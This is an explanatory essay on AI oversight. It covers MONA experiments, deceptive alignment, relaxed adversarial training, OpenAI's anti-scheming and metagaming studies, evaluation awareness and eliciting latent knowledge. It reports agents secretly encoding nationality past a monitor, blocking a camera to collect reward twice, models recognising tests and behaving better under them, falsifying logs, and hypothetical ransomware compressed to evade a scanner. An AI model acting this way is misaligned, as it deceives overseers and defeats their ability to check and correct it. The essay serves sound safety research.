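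In the second setting, the model judges invented loan applications. It first rewrites each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any hint of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicates the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicates it every time.

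The ordinary agents scored almost perfectly, which should have been impossible without using nationality, but their penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agents did far worse, so nationality was affecting their decisions. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. In the summary, she had "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was listed as Welsh and "very little disposable income" when she was listed as English, though her finances were the same. The MONA agents scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality hardly affected their results.

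The monitor's penalty made little difference. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still encoded nationality secretly. The researchers suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention it before this training began.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with no language model. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, for a reward of 1, and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice.

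To set the approval, the researchers trained a policy that pushes in only one box and used the reward it could expect from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't help this policy, so blocking earns no extra approval. With a one-step training horizon, the agent behaved as intended. As the researchers lengthened the horizon towards the full 50 steps, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where cheating took few steps.

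They also added random errors to the approval. Very noisy approval made the one-step agent incompetent, but a somewhat longer horizon made it competent again before the cheating began. Lindner put the workable range at about 5 to 15 steps and said the noise did much less damage than he had expected. He also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error, since an overseer with a consistent blind spot could be a bigger problem.

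A fourth setting, an auction game, produced nothing useful because ordinary training led to no lasting cheating for MONA to prevent. The team expected this training to teach two bidding agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried various forms of collusion, such as signalling a high limit with an opening bid of 0.0001, but then settled into bidding up to their limits.

Farquhar and colleagues published the work at ICML 2025, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. The main follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), is by an independent researcher. It gives figures for a version of the grid experiment that trains a neural network. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% cheating and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath took these figures from the original team's released data, so they confirm the team's findings but are not a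 new replication.

Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. One classifier estimates how likely an action is to belong to intended behaviour, another estimates how likely it is to belong to cheating, and the approval is the first estimate minus the second. The best run produced no cheating, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It lasted 1,536 training steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has had little chance to learn to cheat, so this run is weak evidence that learned approval prevents cheating. The second classifier also had to learn what the cheating looks like, and MONA's main claimed advantage is that the overseer shouldn't need to know that.

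### Why the overseer can miss the cheating

Developers usually deal with cheating by noticing it and changing the reward. In the loan experiment, the monitor missed the coded summaries, but the MONA agents still didn't learn to write them, so preventing this cheating didn't require noticing it. MONA reinforces the first move of a cheat only if the move looks better to the overseer than the honest alternatives. Lindner expects most such moves to look strange, so an overseer would mark them down without knowing their purpose.

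Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money that discovers it can do so by sending ransomware. Its developers scan outgoing code and penalise whatever the scanner catches. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the ransomware would still make money. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless that looks like a better step to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

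MONA doesn't require the overseer to know the agent's objective either, since the score depends only on the action and the situation. MONA changes which habits training builds up. Filan distinguished bad behaviour that training rewarded from bad behaviour that the model already had and training never rewarded, and Lindner agreed that MONA mostly addresses the first. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent might choose an action now to commit its future self to its own goals. Byrnes likewise thinks an agent trained this way could still acquire long-term aims.

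The protection also depends on keeping results out of the approval. In one version of the loan experiment, the team let a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval for the summary. The cheating returned, because the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone and the frozen copy detected it. A prediction market could fail similarly, because traders who spotted the hidden nationality would forecast a high reward without saying why. If the overseer carries out the whole task in the real world and scores the first action by the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

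Filan pointed out that the danger depends on how much the overseer understands. An overseer who doesn't know that an action leads to a high reward won't approve it for that reason, and one who sees the whole scheme will reject it. The danger arises when the overseer correctly foresees a good result but not the bad way of getting there. For example, an overseer might approve a company structure that looks certain to make money without realizing that it will do so through something shady. Lindner thought this would be uncommon when a person imagines the future unaided, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

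### Cheating in one step and fooling the overseer

MONA does nothing to prevent cheating that fits inside a single step, such as a chatbot flattering its users. In the test-writing setting, agents sometimes wrote code that handled each test as a separate case and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long code.

Farquhar and colleagues think this kind of cheating is usually easier to catch, since a single action gives an agent fewer ways to mislead anyone. They advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. For a research agent, that might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day. With a strongly superhuman system, the safe step could be very short,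 and nobody knows how short.

Developers can also train an agent to look a few steps ahead, but the effect isn't always predictable. Lindner described two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead correctly picks the first path. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9 and picks the wrong one. If it looks three steps ahead, it compares 91 with −91 and is right again. Similarly, a one-step agent could make the first move of a cheat because that move happens to look good immediately. The team therefore offers no guarantee, though it considers such accidents much less dangerous than a search for ways to cheat.

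The agent also has an incentive to influence the approval itself. Byrnes expects its explanations to become more elaborate over time and turn into subtle manipulation, and even outright disinformation where the auditors can't check. He still thinks this is much less bad than the agent manipulating them into helping it escape. He accepts that the method achieves its narrow aim of avoiding training a system to seek power in the real world.

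The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an overseer can also be fooled when imagining an action's results. In his example, as Filan recounted it, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer imagines how the rest will go. If the overseer pictures a book that sells well and doesn't realise it will be propaganda, they reward the AI for starting to write propaganda. Lindner conceded that an optimal agent under MONA might behave like this. He doubted that training would find such a strategy, because training moves by small improvements, and each one would have to look better than honest work. Filan was less sure, and imagined a chemistry agent that happens to make something mildly intoxicating. The overseer foresees feeling good about it and approves, and each slightly stronger version gets a little more approval.

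### How much ability the method gives up

MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Byrnes thinks the loss in performance will be "super high" for systems capable enough to transform society, though it might be zero or even negative for today's systems.

His argument begins with how strange such an agent would be. It would be like an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world will end the moment they press Send, and that their boss will then judge whether the email had seemed like a good idea. Even a lazy human employee cares a little about next week's meeting, but this one cares only about how the next step looks to the boss. Everything that moves the project forward therefore has to come from the boss's judgement.

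Byrnes doubts that the boss could do this. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what tempering temperature its factory uses. This may be an excellent question, but only somebody deep in the project would know. The boss has to do more than find the proposal reasonable, because she must pick it out from a thousand or a million similar ones as the one that helps. To do that, she would have to redo much of the project herself. Byrnes expects the same difficulty whenever the purpose of a step is to find something out, because the reasons for wanting to know are hard to explain to an outsider.

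The usual example of an unforeseeable strategy is "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a mistake at first but turned out to be brilliant. Byrnes uses it to illustrate the drawback of approving actions before their results are known, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They also say that, almost by definition, MONA will get less reward than ordinary training, but they think this is worth accepting when nobody can tell whether a strange strategy is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward.

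Lindner's main reply is that judging is easier than inventing. He often reads a student's research proposal and thinks somebody should definitely do it, though he would never have come up with it himself. An agent trained on his approval could therefore become a better researcher than he is, and one trained on the approval of better researchers could become better still. He claims only that such an agent could be good enough for jobs like automating alignment research, not that it would match the best system ordinary training could produce.

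The paper gives this reply some support with a theorem. If the approval equals the reward expected from letting an expert finish the task, the MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert. But the theorem requires an accurate approval value for every situation the agent reaches. Byrnes's auditor couldn't provide one because she hasn't followed the project, so the theorem doesn't resolve his objection.

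In another exchange, under the team's announcement, a commenter worried that the agent would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. Rohin Shah, one of the authors, replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking "Book", so the agent would waste some clicks and still get the table. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click. This is convincing for a booking, where the overseer can follow everything that has happened, but less so for the aeroplane.

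The experiments don't settle the dispute. The MONA agents wrote better code than the ordinary ones, but the researchers had deliberately chosen a task with a faulty reward. Byrnes worries about tasks where the results are a good guide and the overseer's foresight is poor. Only the grid with noisy approval comes close to testing this, but the errors in the approval were random.

How much a developer would lose by adopting MONA also depends on what it does now. Lindner noted that chatbot training from human ratings already works much like MONA, because it usually optimises one response at a time. The change would matter for agents that work for hours or days. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025 because, Shah explained, there wasn't much serious cheating yet. That reason is much weaker now, because OpenAI's agents put so much effort into understanding and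 fooling their grader in the summer of 2026, though the episode doesn't show that MONA would have prevented this behaviour.

Filan, who follows computer Go, noted that commentators found Move 37 unusual but didn't dismiss it, and that Lee Sedol thought about it for a long time. A top player might have approved the move, even if a good amateur would not. People can make sense of other surprising moves by Go programs by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200. To measure the lost performance more directly, Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program as strong as a good amateur, and seeing how far it could surpass the program that judged it. If it stalled near amateur level, Byrnes's estimate of the loss would look about right, at least for Go. Lindner liked the idea but said DeepMind probably shouldn't spend $500 million on it.

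## The case for finding the objective first

MONA controls which habits training rewards, but its designers accept that an agent could still have aims that nobody rewarded. An overseer who only scores steps might never find out. The case for finding the objective first starts from that gap:

1. Several different objectives lead a system to write the same approved steps in training.
2. In new situations, those objectives lead to different behaviour.
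3. A system that understands its training has a reason to write approved steps, whatever its objective.
4. Assurance about new situations therefore requires evidence about the objective itself.

A wrong objective can produce the same behaviour as the intended one in training and different behaviour later. Finding it is an ordinary engineering problem if testers can keep varying the situation until the behaviour differs. It is much harder if the system can recognise a test, because it can then pass on purpose.

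### Many objectives, one set of steps

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a lamp that comes on ten seconds after somebody presses a button. In training, the button is the only way to turn on the lamp, and the reward depends only on the light. A system whose objective is light and a system whose objective is pressing buttons will both press as often as they can. The training data does contain evidence of which objective is rewarded, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But training adjusts a system according to what it does, and both systems do the same thing, so this evidence does not lead training to change the second system's objective.

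More varied training helps, and a second switch would separate these two systems immediately. But it is hard to be sure that training has ruled out every alternative. If we measure an objective's complexity by the number of bits it takes to write down, the number of simpler alternatives grows exponentially with the complexity of the intended objective. There are about a million strings shorter than 20 bits and about a trillion shorter than 40. This count overstates the problem, because most of those strings would describe nonsense or objectives that fail immediately in training. Hubinger and colleagues call excluding the rest very difficult, though not impossible.

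*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states this point formally. It considers a system whose behaviour depends on some feature that correlates with being tested, such as the structure of the prompts. The system might have overfitted to the tests, or it might have different objectives in different settings. The two cases look the same within the tests. The system doesn't need to recognise tests reliably, because any correlation is enough.

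None of this shows how often training produces a wrong objective. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a forum post, argues that this gap matters less than people think. It complains that many researchers try to rebut the plausibility arguments in Hubinger and colleagues' paper, as if weakening the case for danger were enough to establish safety. Nobody knows how to rule out misaligned mesa-optimisers, and the post calls for a positive argument that they won't appear. It is fair to ask this of anyone who claims assurance of safety, but the request doesn't help estimate how likely the problem is.

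### When the objectives come apart

Hubinger and colleagues also describe some cleaning robots that would do well in training. One robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible, so if it gets the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another's is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it will eventually discover that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. A third's is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed.

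The third robot is the hardest to oversee. Its behaviour will change when it learns where the dirt goes, even if the house stays exactly as it was in training. Testing it in more houses might not reveal this.

But a new situation doesn't always bring out a difference, let alone a dangerous one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, discusses this in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Suppose an AI system always has access to a button that gives it more computing power. The button would help with almost any task, but training has taught the system not to press it. Meeting a Miami Dolphins fan for the first time would be a new situation for the system, but it probably wouldn't lead the system to press the button.

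Probably not, and its developers can check something very similar in advance. They can leave fans of the Jets and the Patriots out of training and see whether the system still ignores the button when it meets them. Carlsmith thinks this would be fairly easy to get right, provided the system isn't trying to mislead anyone.

The change that most concerns him is the first time a system has a genuine opportunity to seize power. Testing how the system would respond means taking the risk that the test is supposed to rule out. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". The problem need not be hopeless. For example, he is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. But people have much more experience with other people than with AI systems.

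### A reason to behave well in training

In the deceptive alignment version of the problem, a system takes good steps as part of a strategy. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid. The agent plays five rounds, and training can change it only after each of the first two. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible.

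If the agent goes to B in the first round, training will make it want A instead, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, training won't change what it wants, and it can go to B in the other three rounds. An agent that wants B and knows the rules will therefore have a perfect training record.

To fake the objective it is being trained for, an agent must care about what happens after training changes it, have some idea of what training selects for, and expect the threat of change to go away eventually. An agent that cares only about the present round will pursue its own objective right away, where the overseer can catch it. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would produce an objective that extends beyond the present round. They think it most plausible when the task itself requires planning across training rounds.

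If such an objective did appear, better marking might not remove it. Once the agent is strategically doing whatever the overseer wants, its own objective hardly affects its behavior in training, so feedback does little to change that objective. Feedback can still make the agent better at working out what the overseer wants, so the overseer would see steady improvement even if the objective stayed the same.

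### Long-term aims from short-term approval

Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* that MONA doesn't rule out an objective that reaches beyond the present step, even though it never lets rewards cross from one step to the next. A system that wants an auditor to approve its next proposal has to predict the auditor's reaction, which depends partly on what the auditor expects to happen afterwards, so having its own expectations about the future helps the system. Since those expectations correlate with approval, training may leave the system with desires about the future as well as a desire for approval.

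Byrnes concedes that training would correct a system that gave up approval now to get something later, but he thinks the system would seldom face that choice in training. While the auditor approves of actions that lead to good results, a desire for good results helps the system win approval, so training strengthens the desire. Only in unfamiliar situations would getting the results it wants and winning approval require different actions. A very capable system might act successfully at its first opportunity, making correction too late.

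The argument depends on the system doing a lot of thinking between outputs. If each step involves only a little hidden computation, Byrnes stops worrying about a sudden betrayal, but also doubts that the system could do much useful work. He is describing a future reinforcement learner that plans using a model of the world, and he warns that readers who expect a different kind of AI may reach other conclusions. The MONA experiments measured cheating but not long-term aims, so they don't show whether he is right.

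One of the two responses Byrnes describes is for developers to try to predict which goals a system will find simple and salient, and arrange training so that it picks up the right one. He thinks this involves too much armchair speculation. He expects these systems to follow a "finders keepers" rule, in which the first goal that predicts the rewards well tends to stick.

He would rather intervene on the system's motivations directly. Suppose developers catch a system trying to escape from a fake environment and penalise it. The same penalty might teach it to dislike escape plans or to dislike getting caught. His proposals for intervening on motivations were still early research, though, and one involved working out how human social instincts operate and then building something similar.

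### Describing inputs that nobody can construct

Even without deception, a good training record guarantees less than one might expect. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger imagines a model that misbehaves at random, with the same unknown probability at every step. He starts by treating every value of that probability as equally likely. If the model behaves acceptably for $n$ steps in training, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in $m$ steps of real use is:

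$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million acceptable steps, the chance of at least one unacceptable step is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and 50% over the next million. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative. But the formula also assumes that real use looks just like training, and a deceptive model would be checking for differences between the two.

The usual way to find such differences first is adversarial training. An adversary, either a person or another model, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. This doesn't work if the adversary can't produce the input. Paul Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A model could behave perfectly until it sees those primes, which it could check with one multiplication. No adversary today could find them to run the test, but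 somebody may well publish them one day. A simpler trigger would be the date, since a model that reads text from the web may be able to tell that it is 2030.

Christiano suggested relaxing the adversary's job, and Hubinger worked out the details. The adversary only has to *describe* a condition, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then estimates how likely the condition is to arise in real use, and how likely the model would be to behave unacceptably if it did. "Unacceptable" is meant narrowly. Honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting are both acceptable, because the aim is to exclude a class of behaviour that a good model could always avoid without giving up much.

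Let $x$ be an input in deployment, $\alpha$ a condition that $x$ may meet, and $C(M,x)$ the event that model $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. Then:

$$P(C(M,x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha(x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}) \cdot P(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x),\, x \sim \text{deploy})$$

During training, the adversary picks the condition, and the penalty is the product of the overseer's two estimates.

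Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checker will be off for 2% of the approval-seeking coding agent's jobs, and that the agent would fake the repair in 90% of those. The product is 0.018. Suppose the agent would also fake the repair in half of all payroll jobs, which make up another 1% and don't overlap with the first group. That adds 0.005, for a true total of 0.023, but the formula takes only the larger product, 0.018. Each product is the probability that a condition and the misbehaviour occur together, so it can't exceed the true total, and it equals the total only when that condition covers all the misbehaviour.

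The adversary can easily cover every case by choosing the condition "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", which Hubinger allows. The second probability is then 1, but the overseer's job gets harder because all the difficulty moves into estimating the first.

Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the model itself, for example a person who can consult the model while answering questions. Such an overseer should have all the information the model has, including which conditions it reacts to. But if the model is deceptive, its amplified version may be deceptive too. He suggests building the overseer from an earlier version of the model that people still trust. If the overseer finds a problem, it can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began, and developers can retrain from just before that.

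### What the overseer would have to see

The overseer can't run the model on the factors of RSA-2048 to see how it behaves, so the overseer has to work that out from the model's internal structure. This is why Hubinger regards transparency as the core problem.

In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer starts out uncertain, so an opaque model gets a high penalty by default. It doesn't pass just because nobody has found anything wrong with it. But some model has to pass eventually, so training must be able to find one that is competitive, acceptable and transparent enough to show that it is acceptable. Hubinger thinks this is the most critical condition and possibly the hardest to meet.

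Before approving a model, the overseer would want to know how the model represents the world, which factors most affect its decisions, and what it would do in situations that nobody can create. If the model runs a search, the overseer would also want to know what objective the search optimizes.

If the most competitive models turn out to be coherent optimisers, it should be possible to divide one into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. The overseer would check that the objective is aligned with what people want. The world model and the search procedure would only need to be neutral, meaning they don't favour some values over others. Without this separation, a preference could be anywhere in the network, and checking the part labelled "objective" would prove little.

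Hubinger would give the model separate components from the start, inspect them to confirm that nothing had leaked from one into another, and reward the model in training for being easy to inspect. His argument for separating out an objective assumes that competitive models have to be coherent optimisers. If they don't, he suggests training a model that has a world model but no objective, and letting a person use its knowledge to make decisions. Other researchers doubt that trained networks divide into such parts.

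Readers of the post also worried that training against the overseer's verdict might teach a model only to look acceptable. The hope was that the overseer would only have to catch the problem before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model isn't trying to fool the overseer, and the danger is ordinary overfitting. If the checks start too late, they would train the model to hide the problem.

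### Reading motives and shaping behaviour

Carlsmith accepts most of the argument so far but is less sure that an overseer has to find the objective. He distinguishes "read access", the ability to read a system's motivations from its internals, from "write access", the ability to set them directly. Developers with only read access might discover that a system is scheming and still not know how to stop it. But they could at least try different kinds of training and see how each one affected its motivations.

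Nobody has full access of either kind to today's models. The alternative is to shape motivations through behaviour, by giving feedback and studying how its effects carry over to new situations. Carlsmith thinks people underrate this approach. We mostly judge each other by behaviour, and experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics. A developer can run an AI system on a huge range of inputs, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each stage of training. Carlsmith expects AI systems to soon go through far more testing than people do, even those in positions of great trust.

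Scheming is the main obstacle, because a good schemer behaves just like a safe system. Testers could offer it a fake opportunity to seize power, but a system smarter than its testers might notice that it was fake. A system that can't tell fake opportunities from real ones could still misbehave only rarely. If it expects one fake opportunity followed by a million real ones and misbehaves 0.1% of the time, it has a one in a thousand chance of failing the test and will take about a thousand of the real opportunities. If the testers catch it, penalising it might only make it better at spotting fakes.

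Better transparency tools would help, but how developers use them also matters. Developers can use a scheming detector's findings to update a model's parameters, or they can keep the detector out of training and use it only to check whether another training method worked. Repeating this cycle of training and checking many times still selects for models that get past the detector, but Carlsmith expects this to happen much more slowly than when models are trained on the detector directly.

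He considers scheming the hardest part of the problem and worries that even moderately good transparency could miss it. But his goal is a reliable science of how AI systems generalise, built from both behaviour and internals. Reading the objective would be one very good source of evidence, and so would knowing a system's reasoning or beliefs, because a plan to deceive people would probably leave traces there too. The first three claims make a strong case that approved steps aren't enough for assurance, but they don't establish that the missing evidence has to be the objective.

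### Training a model not to scheme

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an attempt to train models not to scheme. Schoen and colleagues taught models to reason from written rules against covert action before acting. Covert actions included secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on tests. After this training, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 0.4% of the time, down from 13%, across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks.

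That is a large improvement, but the models often wrote that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this belief changed the models' behavior, which was better when they thought they were in an alignment test and worse when they didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from better recognition of tests.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed this up in March 2026 with *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. "Metagaming" is their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. They examined a stage of o3's original training that rewarded capability and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks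 were alignment tests. This supports the claim that ordinary training can teach a model about its own evaluation without anyone intending it.

The reasoning also responded to incentives. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above some threshold would block its deployment. The model mentioned being evaluated more often as training went on. There was no such increase when they said that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment.

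However, knowing about the test did not make o3 reliably well behaved. In several tests it metagamed a lot and still took the misaligned action most of the time. It could also recognise an alignment test but guess wrongly what the graders wanted. A model has to get both right to deceive its graders, and o3 at this stage often did not.

The ordinary safety training that came next had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI says the final model's misbehaviour there seemed to come at least partly from concern about consequences for its deployment or capabilities. This is some evidence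 that the model cares about what happens after the test, which deceptive alignment requires, but it comes from one artificial scenario.

The apparent success of the log test has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the graders. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart.

### Tests that look inside

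Because a model can know it is being tested without writing that down, researchers have started to measure this awareness in other ways. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, counts how often models bring up being tested unprompted. It separately measures how well they can tell evaluations from real use when asked. A model that doesn't mention testing but can identify evaluations when asked could still be acting on what it knows.

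Changing the activations gives more direct evidence. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of a model that almost never misbehaved in evaluations but often represented them internally as tests. When the researchers suppressed the activations related to this awareness, the model misbehaved more. The paper takes this as a sign that awareness, more than genuine alignment, had produced the good results. That is a reasonable reading, although suppressing activations can disturb other things in a network. The paper also argues that models sometimes misbehave to give researchers what they seem to want. If so, awareness of a test could instead make a model look less aligned than it is.

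The problem already affects decisions about real systems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. The paper studied six open-weight models and separated what a model represents internally from what it writes and from what affects its behaviour. It tracked these at several stages of training for one family of models.

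In everyday use, metagaming seems to be rare. OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. None of these cases showed that the model knew it was in real use. The low rates are reassuring, but they cover only the metagaming that models write out. OpenAI is therefore using the metagaming it can still read to check whether other detection methods work.

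## The case for asking less than the full objective

An overseer might need to look inside a system but not need to find its goal. Paul Christiano wants the overseer to have whatever information the system has about how good its actions are. Evan Hubinger has proposed checking for one property that rules out deception, such as myopia, which means optimizing only for the present output. Neither proposal requires a full account of the system's goal.

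### Informed oversight

Christiano's main example is an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. Its owner wants no attacks, so the agent gets a high reward whenever none seems to have happened. The agent can earn this reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. The owner could record every bit that crosses the network and still not know which the agent had done, because the bits mean almost nothing to someone who can't tell what they do.

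The owner lacks what Christiano calls informed oversight, the ability to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. An overseer smarter than the agent may still lack this ability. For example, an agent asked to write an original story might copy one from an obscure book. The agent only needs to know that one book, but the overseer might have to search every book to discover the copying.

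Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, states the condition more formally. Let $U(y)$ be the true value of an action $y$ to the overseer, and $B(y)$ the reward the overseer gives it. Maximising the reward is the same as doing what the overseer wants if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to the agent. Roughly, this means the agent can't predict which way the estimate will be wrong.

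Suppose the owner gives the agent a reward of 0.8 for blocking an attack and 0.9 for disabling the alarms, which makes the network look quieter. If the agent can tell that disabling the alarms is worth nothing, it can predict the owner's mistake and disable them to get the higher reward. A mistake that neither could foresee is less dangerous, although the agent might still find it by trial and error during training.

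One reader asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low score to anything it didn't understand. He replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent limited to well-understood actions would fall behind other systems. The rule's meaning in practice is also unclear, since any action has some consequences the overseer understands and others it doesn't.

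The reader also suggested asking the agent to explain itself. But the overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and an agent that seeks approval has no reason to volunteer that. A second AI system could argue the other side, an arrangement called debate, but someone would have to show that debate works. A short explanation also may not convey knowledge that the agent drew from complicated patterns across its training data.

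Approving actions before their results are known, as MONA does, doesn't completely remove the problem. Christiano points out that overseers often approve of an action because similar ones worked in the past. Suppose the alarms stayed quiet the last time the agent changed a certain setting. The overseer may approve the same change again without realising that it silenced the alarms. Overseers could refuse to reason from experience, but they would then be much worse at judging actions.

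### What it means to know everything a system knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define what it means for an overseer to be better informed than the system it oversees. He called this property ascription universality. Informally, once we have heard what the overseer thinks, learning what the system believes should never change our minds.

We can find out what the overseer believes by asking it. The system might answer dishonestly or not answer questions at all, so we have to ascribe beliefs to it instead. If it plays chess, we could assume it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. If it outputs 1 when given a prime number, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, we could say it knows the number is prime.

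Christiano requires the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that *any* reasonable method would ascribe to the system, so he doesn't have to choose one method. A method is reasonable if it doesn't do the difficult computation itself. A program that always prints "yes" answers correctly when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to say the program knew the theorem was true.

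Let $\mathbb{E}_A$ stand for the overseer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}_C$ for those ascribed to the system, and $\mathbb{E}$ for our own. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple piece of information $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}_A[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)\right]$$

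Let $X$ be 1 if an attack got through and 0 if it didn't. Suppose we learn that the overseer puts the chance that an attack got through at 90% and the system puts it at 10%. For the equation to hold, our own estimate must then be 90%. If we thought the system might have noticed something the overseer had missed, its 10% would lower our estimate, and the equation would not hold.

Christiano settled for an overseer that *we* would trust because no overseer could meet the standard of having more accurate beliefs about everything. Even learning a true fact moves some beliefs in the wrong direction. Our trust could still be misplaced, since, as Rohin Shah noted, a convincing but invalid argument would satisfy the definition.

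Christiano says the overseer only has to learn what facts the model "knows", which is a narrower task than understanding the whole system. His example is linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. It takes much less work than designing the line by hand, but he thinks it probably doesn't "know" anything its user doesn't.

Suppose training a more capable system produces a program that reasons from the rules of poker and the assumption that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer with access to the training data can check the assumption against past games, conclude that it is probably true, and follow the same deductions. A program that simulates the whole room atom by atom is much harder to follow. The simulation contains only atoms, so the overseer first has to find a rule that connects them to people like Alice and Bob.

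Christiano suggested several overseers that might be universal, including debates in which the debaters train alongside the system and can use its parameters and activations. He didn't think any of the practical versions would plausibly work without further ideas.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A trained predictor predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos. The system then searches for actions whose predicted videos people would rate highly.

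Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, and another might let the thief leave with the diamond while the camera shows a fake. Both end with a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so both get a good rating.

The developers in this example wrote the objective into the search, so nobody needs to discover it. They could know exactly what the system is looking for and still lose the diamond. They lack a fact about the world that the predictor has already taken into account, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted the misleading video. The example shows that finding the objective isn't always enough. A more realistic system would also learn parts of its search, and Christiano and his co-authors would want to ask questions of those parts too.

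"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims to get the predictor to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", which are about the diamond, not about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. The paper leaves out borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years. It calls this the narrow version of the problem and argues that solving it may be enough to use AI safely.

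The obvious approach is to attach a "reporter" to the predictor, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, hoping it will still answer honestly in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce: a direct translator, which puts the information in the predictor's computation into human terms, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

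| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault visibly stops a thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

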